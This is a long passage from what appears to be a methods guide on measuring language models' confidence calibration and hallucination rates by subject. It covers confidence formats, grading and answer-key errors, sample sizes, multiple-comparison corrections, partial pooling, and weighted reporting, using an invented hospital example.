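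Most other methods for finding weak groups, known as slice discovery, also look for high error rates. Early ones depended on labels already in the data, but *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that the relevant label may be missing. *Domino* (2022) groups examples by their learned representations and the model's errors on them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains failures in terms of concepts that people recognise, but requires training a separate model. If a person can recognise a suspicious group on sight, the search can require far fewer labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program chose which examples a person should check. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this method reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the labels.

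Whichever method finds a group, someone has to work out what its members have in common, and a plausible description can be wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of people using such tools on images, therefore checked whether the model did worse on images that matched each description, as well as how many images in the group matched it. A tester can do the same with text. If the confident errors seem to involve drugs with similar names, the tester can write new questions about such drugs and run the model on them. If the model is overconfident on those too, similar drug names belong on the list of subjects for the next test.

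## Recording and grading the model's confidence

The tester records how confident the model is in each answer and decides whether the answer is right. Either step can produce a difference between subjects that has nothing to do with the model. For example, the software that reads the replies may miss more of them in one subject than in another, or the grader may be stricter in one subject. Cacioli has corrected three of his papers, including the Atlas, because of errors like these.

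### Four ways to record confidence

| Method | Extra cost | Models that allow it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A few words, or one more request per question | Nearly all | Most replies use a few round values |
| Token probability | Almost none | Open models, and commercial ones whose provider supplies the probabilities | The same answer scores differently under different prompts |
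| Agreement between repeated answers | Several complete answers per question | Nearly all | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Answer or abstain | None | Nearly all | Many models rarely abstain |

Stated confidence numbers are easy to collect, but models use very little of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) reports that the median model in the Atlas gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions, so a cut-off in the middle of the scale would withhold very few answers.

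A scale from 0 to 20 may work slightly better. Dai and Wang found that it made every model's confidence more informative, though GPT-5.2's score on their measure rose only from 0.92 to 0.95. The measure comes from psychology experiments with two possible answers, and Cacioli argues that it doesn't suit open-ended questions. Dai and Wang tested the models on four-option questions and school mathematics, so the gain is uncertain.

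The wording of the request also matters. Cacioli reanalysed data on 11 older models, ten benchmarks and 17 ways of asking for confidence. He counted a model as failing on a benchmark if a confidence cut-off of 90 gave no usable signal because the model was confident about nearly everything, doubtful about nearly everything, or more confident when wrong. Between 19% and 60% of the model-benchmark pairs failed, depending on the way of asking. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes from earlier comparisons that no way of asking is best everywhere. A tester can at least use the same wording in every subject.

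Token probabilities come with the answer and take almost no extra computation, but providers of commercial models often restrict access to them. For long answers, the tester can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true", as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) did. Token probabilities are harder to interpret in a model that reasons before it answers. Its reasoning may already contain the final answer, so the tokens of that answer may have a high probability even if the reasoning was wrong.

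Token probabilities also depend heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models and measured each answer's token probabilities under different prompts. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, although the answers and their grades were identical. A tester who used one prompt for law and the other for medicine could find a large difference in self-knowledge where none existed.

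Testers can measure agreement between repeated answers without special access to the model, but each repetition adds to the cost. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used four answers per question by default and 32 for competition mathematics. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 per question. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on 77% of the four-option science questions from GPQA, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is now old, but a smaller, exploratory check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found a similar pattern. Some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options, so testers should shuffle the options between repetitions.

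Telling a model to answer or abstain takes no extra work, but it records only whether the model answered, so the tester has to run the questions again if the hospital later wants a more cautious system. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned zero, and a wrong answer lost anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions with severe penalties. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

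Wang and colleagues then applied the best rule themselves, withholding each answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. This improved all ten models' scores on the hardest questions. GPT-5 mini's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every score stayed below zero, and a model would get zero by declining every question, so the stated confidence was informative but still much too high. Some newer models abstain far more readily, as ChatGPT Astra did in the Arctic science test.

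### Matching the deployed system

The best format for recording confidence is usually the one the deployed system will use, because results in one format may not hold in another. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) gave 20 models 524 short tasks that tested skills such as attention, learning and social reasoning. One task asked which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right. A model with good self-knowledge would withdraw its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

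In the Atlas, the same 20 models had stated their confidence. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.00 between their AUROCs on the two tests. In these corrected results, some models did badly on one test and well on the other.

| Model | Keep or withdraw | AUROC of stated confidence in the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers | 0.765 |
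| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers | 0.745 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones | 0.505 |

The format may not be the only cause of the mismatch. The tests used different questions, and many models made so few mistakes on the battery that their AUROCs are imprecise. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.44. But stated confidence gave stable results when only the questions changed. The same 20 models' AUROCs on two samples of MMLU, with few questions in common, had a correlation of 0.88. The mismatch therefore seems likely to come from the change of format, the change of task, or both, and a tester who changes either has no reason to expect the same result.

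Other studies also find that the signals overlap only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than a calibrated measure did, but independently helped predict when each of four models would abstain.

The test should copy the deployed system's instructions, search tools, answer length and confidence scale. Kim and Kang recommend checking confidence under the prompt in use, since a correction they fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. If the deployed system only answers or declines, the main test should record that choice. A second run that asks for a confidence number may help explain a failure, but good numbers in that run don't show that the system will decline when it should.

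### Confidence values that the model never gave

In the first version of the Atlas, most of the confidence values recorded for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had not come from the model. Cacioli's program searched each response for the word "Confidence" followed by a number, then for any number from 0 to 100. If it found neither, it recorded 50, as it did in 980 of the model's 1,500 records. The recorded values varied more than any other model's, but their AUROC was 0.530, hardly better than chance, and Cacioli described this as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC was 0.800.

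The inserted values explain almost the entire drop. Suppose the program inserts a default into a share $m$ of the records, equally often for right and wrong answers, and the default is lower than every genuine value. If $A$ is the AUROC of the genuine values, the recorded AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{recorded}} = 0.5 + (1-m)^2\,(A - 0.5)$$

Only pairs with two genuine values carry information, and the other pairs average 0.5. When $m$ is 0.65 and $A$ is 0.80, the formula gives 0.537, very close to the false result.

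The program also inserted the default of 50 more often in some subjects than in others, from 59% of natural science questions to 74% of factual recall questions. If the model's genuine confidence averaged 95 in both, the recorded averages would be 68.5 in science and 61.7 in factual recall, a gap of about 7 points created by the software alone. The defaults would also make the model look badly underconfident, because about 90% of the answers that received one were right.

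Cacioli could remove the false values because none of the affected models ever stated a confidence of 50. If the default had been 90, a confidence that models often state, he could not have told default values from stated ones without checking the raw replies. A program should therefore leave missing values blank, and the tester should keep every raw reply. Even after the correction, Cacioli advises against interpreting GPT-oss-120B's results by subject, because the questions on which it stated a confidence were not a random sample.

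The battery had a similar fault. In the battery's only group of free-text tasks, DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of the 72 questions. The software recorded these as wrong answers that the model had kept and bet on. This made R1's extreme caution look like overconfidence, and Cacioli originally concluded that R1 was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

### Right answers marked wrong

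Grading errors are harder to notice than missing values, because every answer still receives a plausible mark. In the TriviaQA study, Cacioli first used a program that accepted an answer only if it matched a listed answer exactly or nearly, so a full sentence containing "Paris" could fail even though "Paris" alone would pass. He later compared the program's marks with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The models' answers differed greatly in length, and the program penalised longer ones.

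He then made the program accept any answer that contained a listed one. Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from being the most informative among the four models to the third most informative. This overturned the main result that less accurate models had more informative confidence. In a further check of 630 responses, about 18% of the answers the new program still rejected were right, and this rate was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others.

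Errors of this kind could just as easily create an apparent difference between two subjects. If a model answers geography questions with one word and legal questions with a paragraph, a grading program that penalises length will make the model look less accurate in law, so its stated confidence there will look too high.

The battery's free-text tasks show how strong the effect can be. The grading program rejected "H₂O" because its characters did not exactly match those in the answer key, and "(1+√5)/2" because the key had "golden ratio". Of the 168 answers it marked wrong, 83 were right, and the models had kept 80 of those. The grading errors therefore made justified confidence look misplaced in 80 cases. The program also made the opposite mistake, accepting 2.7141 where the key had 2.7183.

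### Why a wrong answer key looks like overconfidence

Even a careful grader will mark answers incorrectly if the answer key is wrong. This is a particular danger in specialised subjects, where few people can check the key and new guidelines may have made its answers out of date.

Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of the questions, with an average confidence to match, and the key wrongly fails a share $k$ of its right answers. Measured accuracy falls to $a(1-k)$, so the model appears overconfident by $ak$. AUROC usually falls too, because confident right answers now count as errors. If the faults in the key have nothing to do with the model's confidence, and no wrong answer happens to match a faulty key, the measured value is

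$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{(1-a)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,ak}{(1-a) + ak}$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC. The table shows the effect when the key fails 10% of the right answers and the true AUROC is 0.80.

| True accuracy | Apparent overconfidence | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 points | 0.76 |
| 90% | 9 points | 0.66 |
| 98% | 9.8 points | 0.55 |

A faulty answer key distorts measured self-knowledge most for the most accurate models, because they make so few real errors that right answers marked wrong soon outnumber the real errors. At 98% accuracy, a model with good self-knowledge would appear to have almost none. A grading program that marks right answers wrong has the same effect. The size and even the direction of the effect can change if these false errors depend on the model's confidence, as they probably did in the TriviaQA study, where Mistral's AUROC was higher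 before the correction (0.855) than after it (0.792).

A tester has reason to suspect the answer key when strong and weak models alike have very low accuracy on a subject, as they did on speech and language pathology in the comparison of medical specialties. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that keeping only the images that models get wrong raised the share with wrong labels in vision benchmarks. The same could happen in any text benchmark that discards easy questions, unless someone checks the remaining answer keys.

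Questions on which several models confidently give the same answer, but the answer key differs, are worth having an expert check. The agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since Ding found that GPT and Claude models shared some mistakes more often than chance would explain. The expert should also check some questions on which the models matched the key, because otherwise every correction will be in the models' favour.

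Experts miss errors too, and the tester can estimate how many by planting some wrong keys among the ones the experts check. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the annotator rejected none of the correct keys on such control questions but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. If a doctor with the same error rates found 10% of a subject's keys to be wrong, the actual share would be about 10%/0.71, or 14%. The 29% is a rough estimate because the annotator saw only 30 controls.

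### Checks to make before comparing subjects

The quickest check is to count, for each subject, the replies without a readable answer, those without a readable confidence, and the abstentions. Each count needs its own column, because an unreadable reply is a fault in the test rather than a result like an abstention. If one subject has many more unreadable replies than the others, the tester should fix the prompt or the program and rerun those questions. With reasoning models, the tester should also check that the program recorded the final confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 in the Atlas, the program sometimes took a confidence from the middle of the model's reasoning. This differed from the final figure in 82 replies, though correcting them changed the AUROC by only 0.003.

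An expert should then grade a sample of answers in every subject without seeing the automatic marks. If few answers were marked wrong, it makes sense to include all of them, because each has a large effect on AUROC, and to add a random sample of those marked right. In *MIRROR* (2026), one author checked 420 automatic labels in this way and disagreed with 42. Of these, 35 came from a single experiment, and all 35 were errors in reading the replies rather than in judging them. A total for the whole benchmark would not have shown that most of the disagreements came from one experiment.

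Graders need to know the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026) avoided using crowdworkers to rate question quality because an earlier study found that crowdworkers disagreed with experts 25% of the time. Graders also need written rules about which answers are equivalent. In *VerifyBench* (2025), graders treated "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer in chemistry and accepted common or Latin names in biology. These rules have to differ between subjects but should be equally strict. In Kim and Kang's study, requiring an exact match instead of accepting any answer that contained the right one lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average. If only one subject had the stricter rule, the rule alone could make the model look about 11 points more overconfident in that subject.

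An AI model can do much of the grading. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compared graders on 330 cases designed to have a known grade. All seven AI graders got at least 96.7% right, while a program with fixed rules got 63.3%. Specialist answers will often be less clear-cut than those cases. The study also found that some grades were based on only the first 2,000 characters of the answer, so the tester should confirm that the grader receives the whole answer.

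The AI grader should not be the model under test. A model that wrongly treats two drugs as safe together may say so with high confidence and then mark its own answer right. The results will then show neither the error nor the overconfidence. The same problem can occur when the tested model writes the answer key, because the key will contain its errors. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 graded 480 responses, some of them its own. An expert who graded responses without seeing its marks agreed with it 90% of the time. This supports the grading overall, but a tester would also want the agreement rate for the model's own answers, to check for favouritism.

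Questions should have the same format in every subject. Agreement between repeated answers can't fall below 25% when there are four options, but it can be far lower when the answer is a number from 0 to 999. GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89% on the four-option science questions and 46% on competition mathematics questions with 1,000 possible answers. The mathematics was also harder for the model, so the format explains only part of that gap, and how much is unknown. A tester who uses multiple-choice questions in medicine and open questions in law won't be able to tell how much of a difference in agreement comes from the format.

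Finally, the tester should run at least part of the test again, preferably on another day. Cacioli repeated the Atlas questions with the model GLM-5 after three months, using the same prompt and settings. Of the 598 questions in both runs, 98.5% were marked the same way both times, but the correlation between the confidence values from the two runs was only 0.71. Overall AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759. In natural science, where the model made three errors in the original run and four in the repeat, it rose from 0.555 to 0.709, so the score for that subject could depend heavily on which run was used.

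Commercial chatbots may also change from day to day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Staff graded the replies by hand against their own benchmark answers. Most replies were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent. If a hospital tests pregnancy questions in March and drug interactions in June, a change in the model between those months could look like a difference between the subjects. Mixing the questions from all subjects within each run avoids this.

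## How many questions each subject needs and how to report the results

Even with a flawless answer key, a test with too few questions in a subject can give a misleading measure of the model's self-knowledge there. The number of questions the model gets wrong matters most, because those are the mistakes it should have caught. Better models make fewer mistakes, so testing them takes more questions.

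### Errors determine the precision of AUROC

Confidence AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and the wrong ones are usually scarce. The Hanley–McNeil formula, from 1982, estimates the score's standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of which questions are in the test:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (R-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (W-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{R\,W}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

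Here $A$ is the AUROC, $R$ the number of right answers and $W$ the number of wrong ones. $Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one. $Q_2$ estimates the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. The table shows the result for an AUROC of 0.75.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% margin |
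|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 20 | 0.047 | ±0.09 |
| 460 | 20 | 0.045 | ±0.09 |
| 230 | 40 | 0.036 | ±0.07 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.022 | ±0.04 |

Doubling the right answers hardly helps, while doubling the wrong ones cuts the standard error by about a quarter.

These figures may be optimistic. The formula assumes that confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones, but models often give nearly all their right answers the same high confidence. Under the opposite assumption, the standard error is 0.065 with 20 errors and 0.029 with 100.

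Comparing two subjects takes more data because both scores are uncertain. Suppose a model's true AUROC differs by 0.1 between two subjects, which is about the average gap between the best and worst groups in the Atlas. Given the table's standard errors, a test with 20 errors in each subject would detect that gap about 32% of the time, and a test with 100 errors in each would detect it about 91% of the time.

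Collecting 100 errors takes 500 questions at 80% accuracy, 1,000 at 90% and 5,000 at 98%. It takes more if the model can abstain, because a declined question has no answer to compare. Harder questions produce errors faster, but the results may not hold for ordinary questions.

Measuring overconfidence takes fewer questions because every answer contributes to the estimate. For a model whose confidence varies little, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is accuracy and $n$ is the number of answers. With 250 answers at 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. A tester who has only a few hundred questions per subject can therefore detect serious overconfidence, but may learn little about whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

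### Hallucination rates and perfect records

The hallucination rate uses only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly, so those are the ones to count. To tell a rate of $p_1$ in one subject from $p_2$ in another, each subject needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\ \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

missed questions. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10% and 30%, $n$ is about 59. A model with 90% accuracy misses one question in ten, so each subject needs about 590 questions. Telling 10% from 20% takes nearly 200 missed questions, or about 2,000 questions in each subject.

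Using unanswerable questions can reduce the number of questions needed, since the model can't answer any of them correctly. Fifty-nine per subject would be enough for the first comparison, but the result would apply only to unanswerable questions.

A perfect record proves less than it appears to. If a model gives dangerous answers at a rate of $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

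$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that gives no dangerous answers to 50 pregnancy questions could still have a dangerous-answer rate of about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions with no dangerous answers.

Some common methods for calculating intervals fail in these cases. Bootstrapping repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the score varies, but if there are no failures to resample, the score never varies and the interval has zero width. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly warns that intervals on its capability tests can be too narrow when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For a simple rate, the Wilson interval works better. With no wrong guesses in 20 missed questions, it runs from 0% to 16%.

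Running the same questions again doesn't make up for having too few. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, found almost no change in the overall score, and settled on a single run. Chance variation between runs was small, but a different set of questions could still give a different score. Near-duplicate questions also add little. Ten questions about one drug's kidney dosing may all depend on a single fact that the model has wrong, so the tester learns much less from them than from ten questions about different drugs.

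### What too few errors did to the Atlas

Cacioli gave each model in the Atlas 250 questions per subject group, but the median number of errors across the 198 scores (six groups for each of 33 models) was only 20. Twenty-eight scores had fewer than ten errors, and the lowest count was two. The median 95% interval was 0.202 wide, slightly wider than the Hanley–McNeil formula gives for 20 errors. In 36% of cases the interval was wider than 0.25, which is wide enough to run from 0.60 (weak discrimination) to 0.85 (good discrimination).

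When Cacioli split the questions in half, the median correlation between the halves was only 0.157 for single-model profiles. The correlation for models' overall AUROCs was 0.868, so the test ranked models fairly consistently.

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much a longer test would help. If a test has reliability $\rho$, a test $k$ times as long has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

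Using all the questions instead of half raises reliability from 0.157 to 0.27. Reaching 0.8, a common standard for a reliable test, would take roughly 11 times as many questions as Cacioli used, or about 2,700 per group and 16,000 in total. MMLU has only 13,869 test questions in these six groups, and only 987 of them are in humanities.

The estimate of 11 times as many questions is uncertain, because another of Cacioli's summaries of the same data gives a correlation between halves of 0.076, which would mean about 24 times as many. However, 0.8 is a demanding target for a tester who doesn't need the whole profile. A hospital that only wants to know whether a model does much worse on pregnancy questions than on the rest needs only about 100 errors in each group.

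Averaging over many models also makes up for short tests. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied and professional group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time.

The public version of AA-Omniscience has the same problem. Jackson and colleagues released a tenth of the original 6,000 questions, about 14 for each of the 42 topics, and they warn that results by domain or topic from this public set aren't reliable. A model with 60% accuracy would fail to answer five or six of a topic's 14 questions correctly, so giving one more wrong answer instead of abstaining would raise its hallucination rate on that topic by about 18 points.

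A small set of questions can be enough for the overall score. Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1. The full version 1.1 should also work for domains, which average 500 questions each. If Gemini 4 Carbon had its overall accuracy of about 59% and hallucination rate of 11% in every domain, its hallucination rate in a single domain would have a margin of error of about 4 points. For a single topic, the margin would be about 11 points, as large as the rate itself.

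### Allowing for many comparisons

The simplest way to limit false alarms when testing many subjects is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight subjects, the threshold for each is 0.00625. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the second smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

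Cacioli used Holm's method on the 15 pairs of groups in the Atlas. Factual recall had a higher average AUROC than natural science, with a p-value of 0.005, which would look convincing by itself. But this was the fifth smallest of the 15 p-values, so it had to be below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, and it narrowly failed.

Correcting for eight comparisons by Bonferroni's method raises the number of missed questions needed per subject from 59 to 96, or about 960 questions in total per subject at 90% accuracy. Without the extra questions, the correction makes it easier to miss a subject that really is bad. A false alarm about pregnancy questions leads to a second round of testing, while a missed failure could harm a patient. It therefore makes sense to use a looser threshold to choose which subjects to retest, and a strict one on the new questions before reporting that a subject is worse than the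 others.

If a subject's result doesn't differ significantly from the rest, that doesn't show the model does well enough in that subject, because with 20 questions almost no subject would differ significantly. The tester should check whether the hospital could accept a result as poor as the worst end of the confidence interval.

### Partial pooling

When each subject has few questions, the tester can get better estimates on average by moving each subject's score towards the mean of all of them. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. In its simplest form, the new estimate is

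$$\tilde{x}_k = B_k\,\bar{x} + (1 - B_k)\,x_k, \qquad B_k = \frac{s_k^2}{s_k^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $x_k$ is the subject's own score, $\bar{x}$ the mean over subjects, $s_k$ the standard error of the subject's score, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true scores across subjects. The tester estimates $\tau$ from the data, as the part of the variation between subjects that sampling error doesn't explain.

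Suppose a model is overconfident by 5 points on average, and its true overconfidence varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 5 points. On 50 pregnancy questions it appears overconfident by 25 points, with a standard error of 6. Partial pooling lowers that estimate to about 13. With 450 questions the standard error would be 2, and the estimate would drop only to about 22.

If the model really is overconfident by 25 points on pregnancy, the pooled estimate of 13 hides about half of the problem. Pooling treats extreme scores as mostly luck, which is usually right but is wrong for the rare subject where the model does fail. This could happen with GPT-5.4's results in the Atlas. Its AUROC on formal reasoning was 0.539, with an interval from 0.452 to 0.631, a weakness that looked too large to be luck. The Atlas profiles have a reliability of about 0.27, so a tester who applied that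 figure to every score would move each one 73% of the way to the model's average. GPT-5.4's formal reasoning score would rise to about 0.65, above the top of its interval.

Partial pooling can also adjust a score too little when its standard error is too small. For example, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro's natural science score is too narrow, so pooling based on it would barely change the score, even though the score rests on only seven errors.

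Pooled estimates are useful for predicting a model's score on a typical subject, but the tester should always publish the unpooled scores beside them. In a subject where errors are dangerous, the model should have to pass on its unpooled score. If that score is far from the others, asking more questions in the subject is a better way to check it than a statistical adjustment.

### Oversampling dangerous subjects

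The table gives invented results for four of the hospital's subjects. The model answered 500 questions on each, although pregnancy makes up only 6% of the questions staff ask.

| Subject | Share of use | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 50% | 440 | 18 | 42 | 30% (20–43%) |
| Adverse reactions | 30% | 450 | 10 | 40 | 20% (11–33%) |
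| Dose adjustment | 14% | 400 | 30 | 70 | 30% (22–40%) |
| Pregnancy | 6% | 400 | 60 | 40 | 60% (50–69%) |

Simply adding up the columns would give a misleading total. The model got 118 of the 2,000 questions wrong, or 5.9%, but that figure counts pregnancy as a quarter of the hospital's work. To predict errors in use, the tester weights each subject's share of wrong answers, $e_k$, by its share of real questions, $w_k$:

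$$\hat{e} = \sum_k w_k\,e_k, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{e_k(1-e_k)}{n_k}}$$

The result is 4.0%, with a margin of about 1.0 point.

Oversampling makes the overall figure only slightly less precise here. If the tester had drawn the 2,000 questions in proportion to use, the margin on the overall figure would have been about 0.8 points instead of 1.0. But only 120 of the questions would have been about pregnancy, and the margin on that subject's share of wrong answers would have been 6 points instead of 3.

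Hallucination rates need slightly different treatment because each subject's rate has a different denominator. The tester should weight the wrong answers and the missed questions separately by usage, then divide the first total by the second. Here that gives 30%, while a usage-weighted average of the four rates gives 29%. The difference can be much larger when accuracy varies more between subjects. For AUROC, it's best to average the subjects' scores, since pooling answers across subjects can distort the result.

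### What to report

The main result should be a table like the one above, with a row for each subject in the original plan. If the model states its confidence, the table should also give overconfidence and AUROC, with intervals. Readers can use the counts of questions and wrong answers to judge how reliable those figures are. Adverse reactions had 500 questions but only ten wrong answers, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of at least 0.12. Another hospital can also use the counts to apply its own usage shares without repeating the test.

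Below the table, a few summary figures can answer different questions.

| Summary | Result | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each subject | 5.9 wrong per 100 questions | Comparing models when use is unknown |
| Weighted by use | 4.0 wrong per 100 questions | Predicting how many errors staff will see |
| Worst subject (pregnancy) | 12.0 wrong per 100 questions | Finding where to restrict or retest |
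| Weighted by use and harm | 13.8 units of harm per 100 questions | Comparing the damage two models might do |

Equal weighting stops a large subject from dominating, but it rarely matches the mix of questions anyone actually asks. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, used 2,000 questions from each of six domains for this reason and averaged their results over the domains. Rivers therefore counted as much as political offices. This is reasonable for comparing methods of measuring confidence, but the average wouldn't predict errors for any real group of users.

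The mix of questions within a subject can also distort measured confidence. In their main finding, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% to 62% when questions had six correct answers instead of one, but its confidence, measured by agreement between repeated answers, fell from 51% to 36%. Agreement fell because the model was giving different correct answers. The model would appear underconfident in a subject with many such questions, so the report should include how many questions accept more than one answer.

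The lowest subject score tends to understate the model's true performance in that subject, because a subject can come last partly through bad luck. If the model were equally good at eight subjects and each score had a standard error of 6 points, we would expect the lowest score to be about 8.5 points below average. A report should give the lowest score with its confidence interval, and retesting that subject on new questions would give a fairer estimate.

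The harm-weighted score multiplies each subject's expected number of wrong answers by the harm per error. In the example, an error about pregnancy counts as ten, an error in dose adjustment as five, and any other error as one. Questions about pregnancy make up 6% of the total but account for 52% of the expected harm. These weights are judgements, so doctors and pharmacists should set them before anyone sees the results, and the report should show how different weights would change the results. If an error about pregnancy counted as five, the score would fall from 13.8 to 10.2 and pregnancy's share of the expected harm would fall to 35%.

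### A risk score based on confident errors

Another way to rank subjects is to look for errors that the model makes with high confidence. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, built a risk score for this and tested it on 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 domains. GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, answered each question under three sets of instructions. The first forced it to answer, the second let it abstain, and the third also told it to check its reasoning before deciding. The score for domain $d$ is

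$$H(d) = \frac{1}{|D_d|}\sum_{i \in D_d}\bigl[\,\text{SD}(p_{i,0},\,p_{i,1},\,p_{i,2}) + \text{OCW}_i\,\bigr]$$

where $D_d$ is the set of questions in the domain and $p_{i,0}$, $p_{i,1}$ and $p_{i,2}$ are the model's confidence under the three instructions, with an abstention counting as 0.5. $\text{OCW}_i$ ("overconfidently wrong") is 1 if the forced answer was wrong with a confidence above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. A domain therefore scores high if the model's confidence changes a lot between instructions, if it makes many confident errors, or both.

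To test whether the score could identify the domains where self-checking helps most, Okutomi compared several ways of ranking the domains with the ranking by benefit. The benefit varied a great deal. Self-checking reduced the model's squared error by 0.101 in medical epidemiology but increased it by 0.064 in technical standards.

| Ranking by | Rank correlation with benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
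| Change in confidence only | −0.04 | −0.65 to 0.64 |
| Confident errors only | 0.71 | 0.18 to 0.97 |
| Full risk score | 0.71 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| Error rate | 0.85 | 0.52 to 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.88 | 0.55 to 1.00 |

Adding the change in confidence didn't improve on a simple count of confident errors. The plain error rate and Brier score did better than both, though the intervals overlap heavily. Okutomi acknowledges this and presents the combined score as a way to describe a domain's problems, not as the best predictor.

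The correlations may also be too high. Okutomi calculated the benefit by subtracting the squared error after self-checking from the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forced answers. Several unlucky questions in a domain would therefore raise both the Brier score and the benefit. A fairer test would calculate the score on half of the questions and the benefit on the other half. Each domain had only 35 to 64 questions, or about 7 to 14 confident errors at the overall rate of 21%.

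A tester can get most of the value of the full score by adding a column for confident errors to the main table. Unlike the full score, that column needs only one run of the questions, and a doctor can understand it without a formula.

### What the laboratories publish

AI companies describe their safety tests in documents called system cards, but these rarely contain such a table. OpenAI came closest in December 2025 with the system card for GPT-5.2, a model it has since replaced. A classifier picked out prompts on business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. A grading model with web access then looked for factual errors in the answers. When GPT-5.2 Thinking could browse the web, its hallucination rate was below 1% in all five subjects.

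That result is broken down by subject and includes law and tax, which are among the subjects people most need. But it measures how often the answers contained errors, not whether the model was less confident in those answers or would decline when it didn't know. A company using the model without web access can't rely on the figure either.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error in these conversations, and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. The card describes both as overall measures and doesn't break them down by subject. OpenAI also cautions that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

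The card's health section reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders judge the quality and safety of the responses, so a higher score isn't evidence that the model knows when it's likely to be wrong about a patient.

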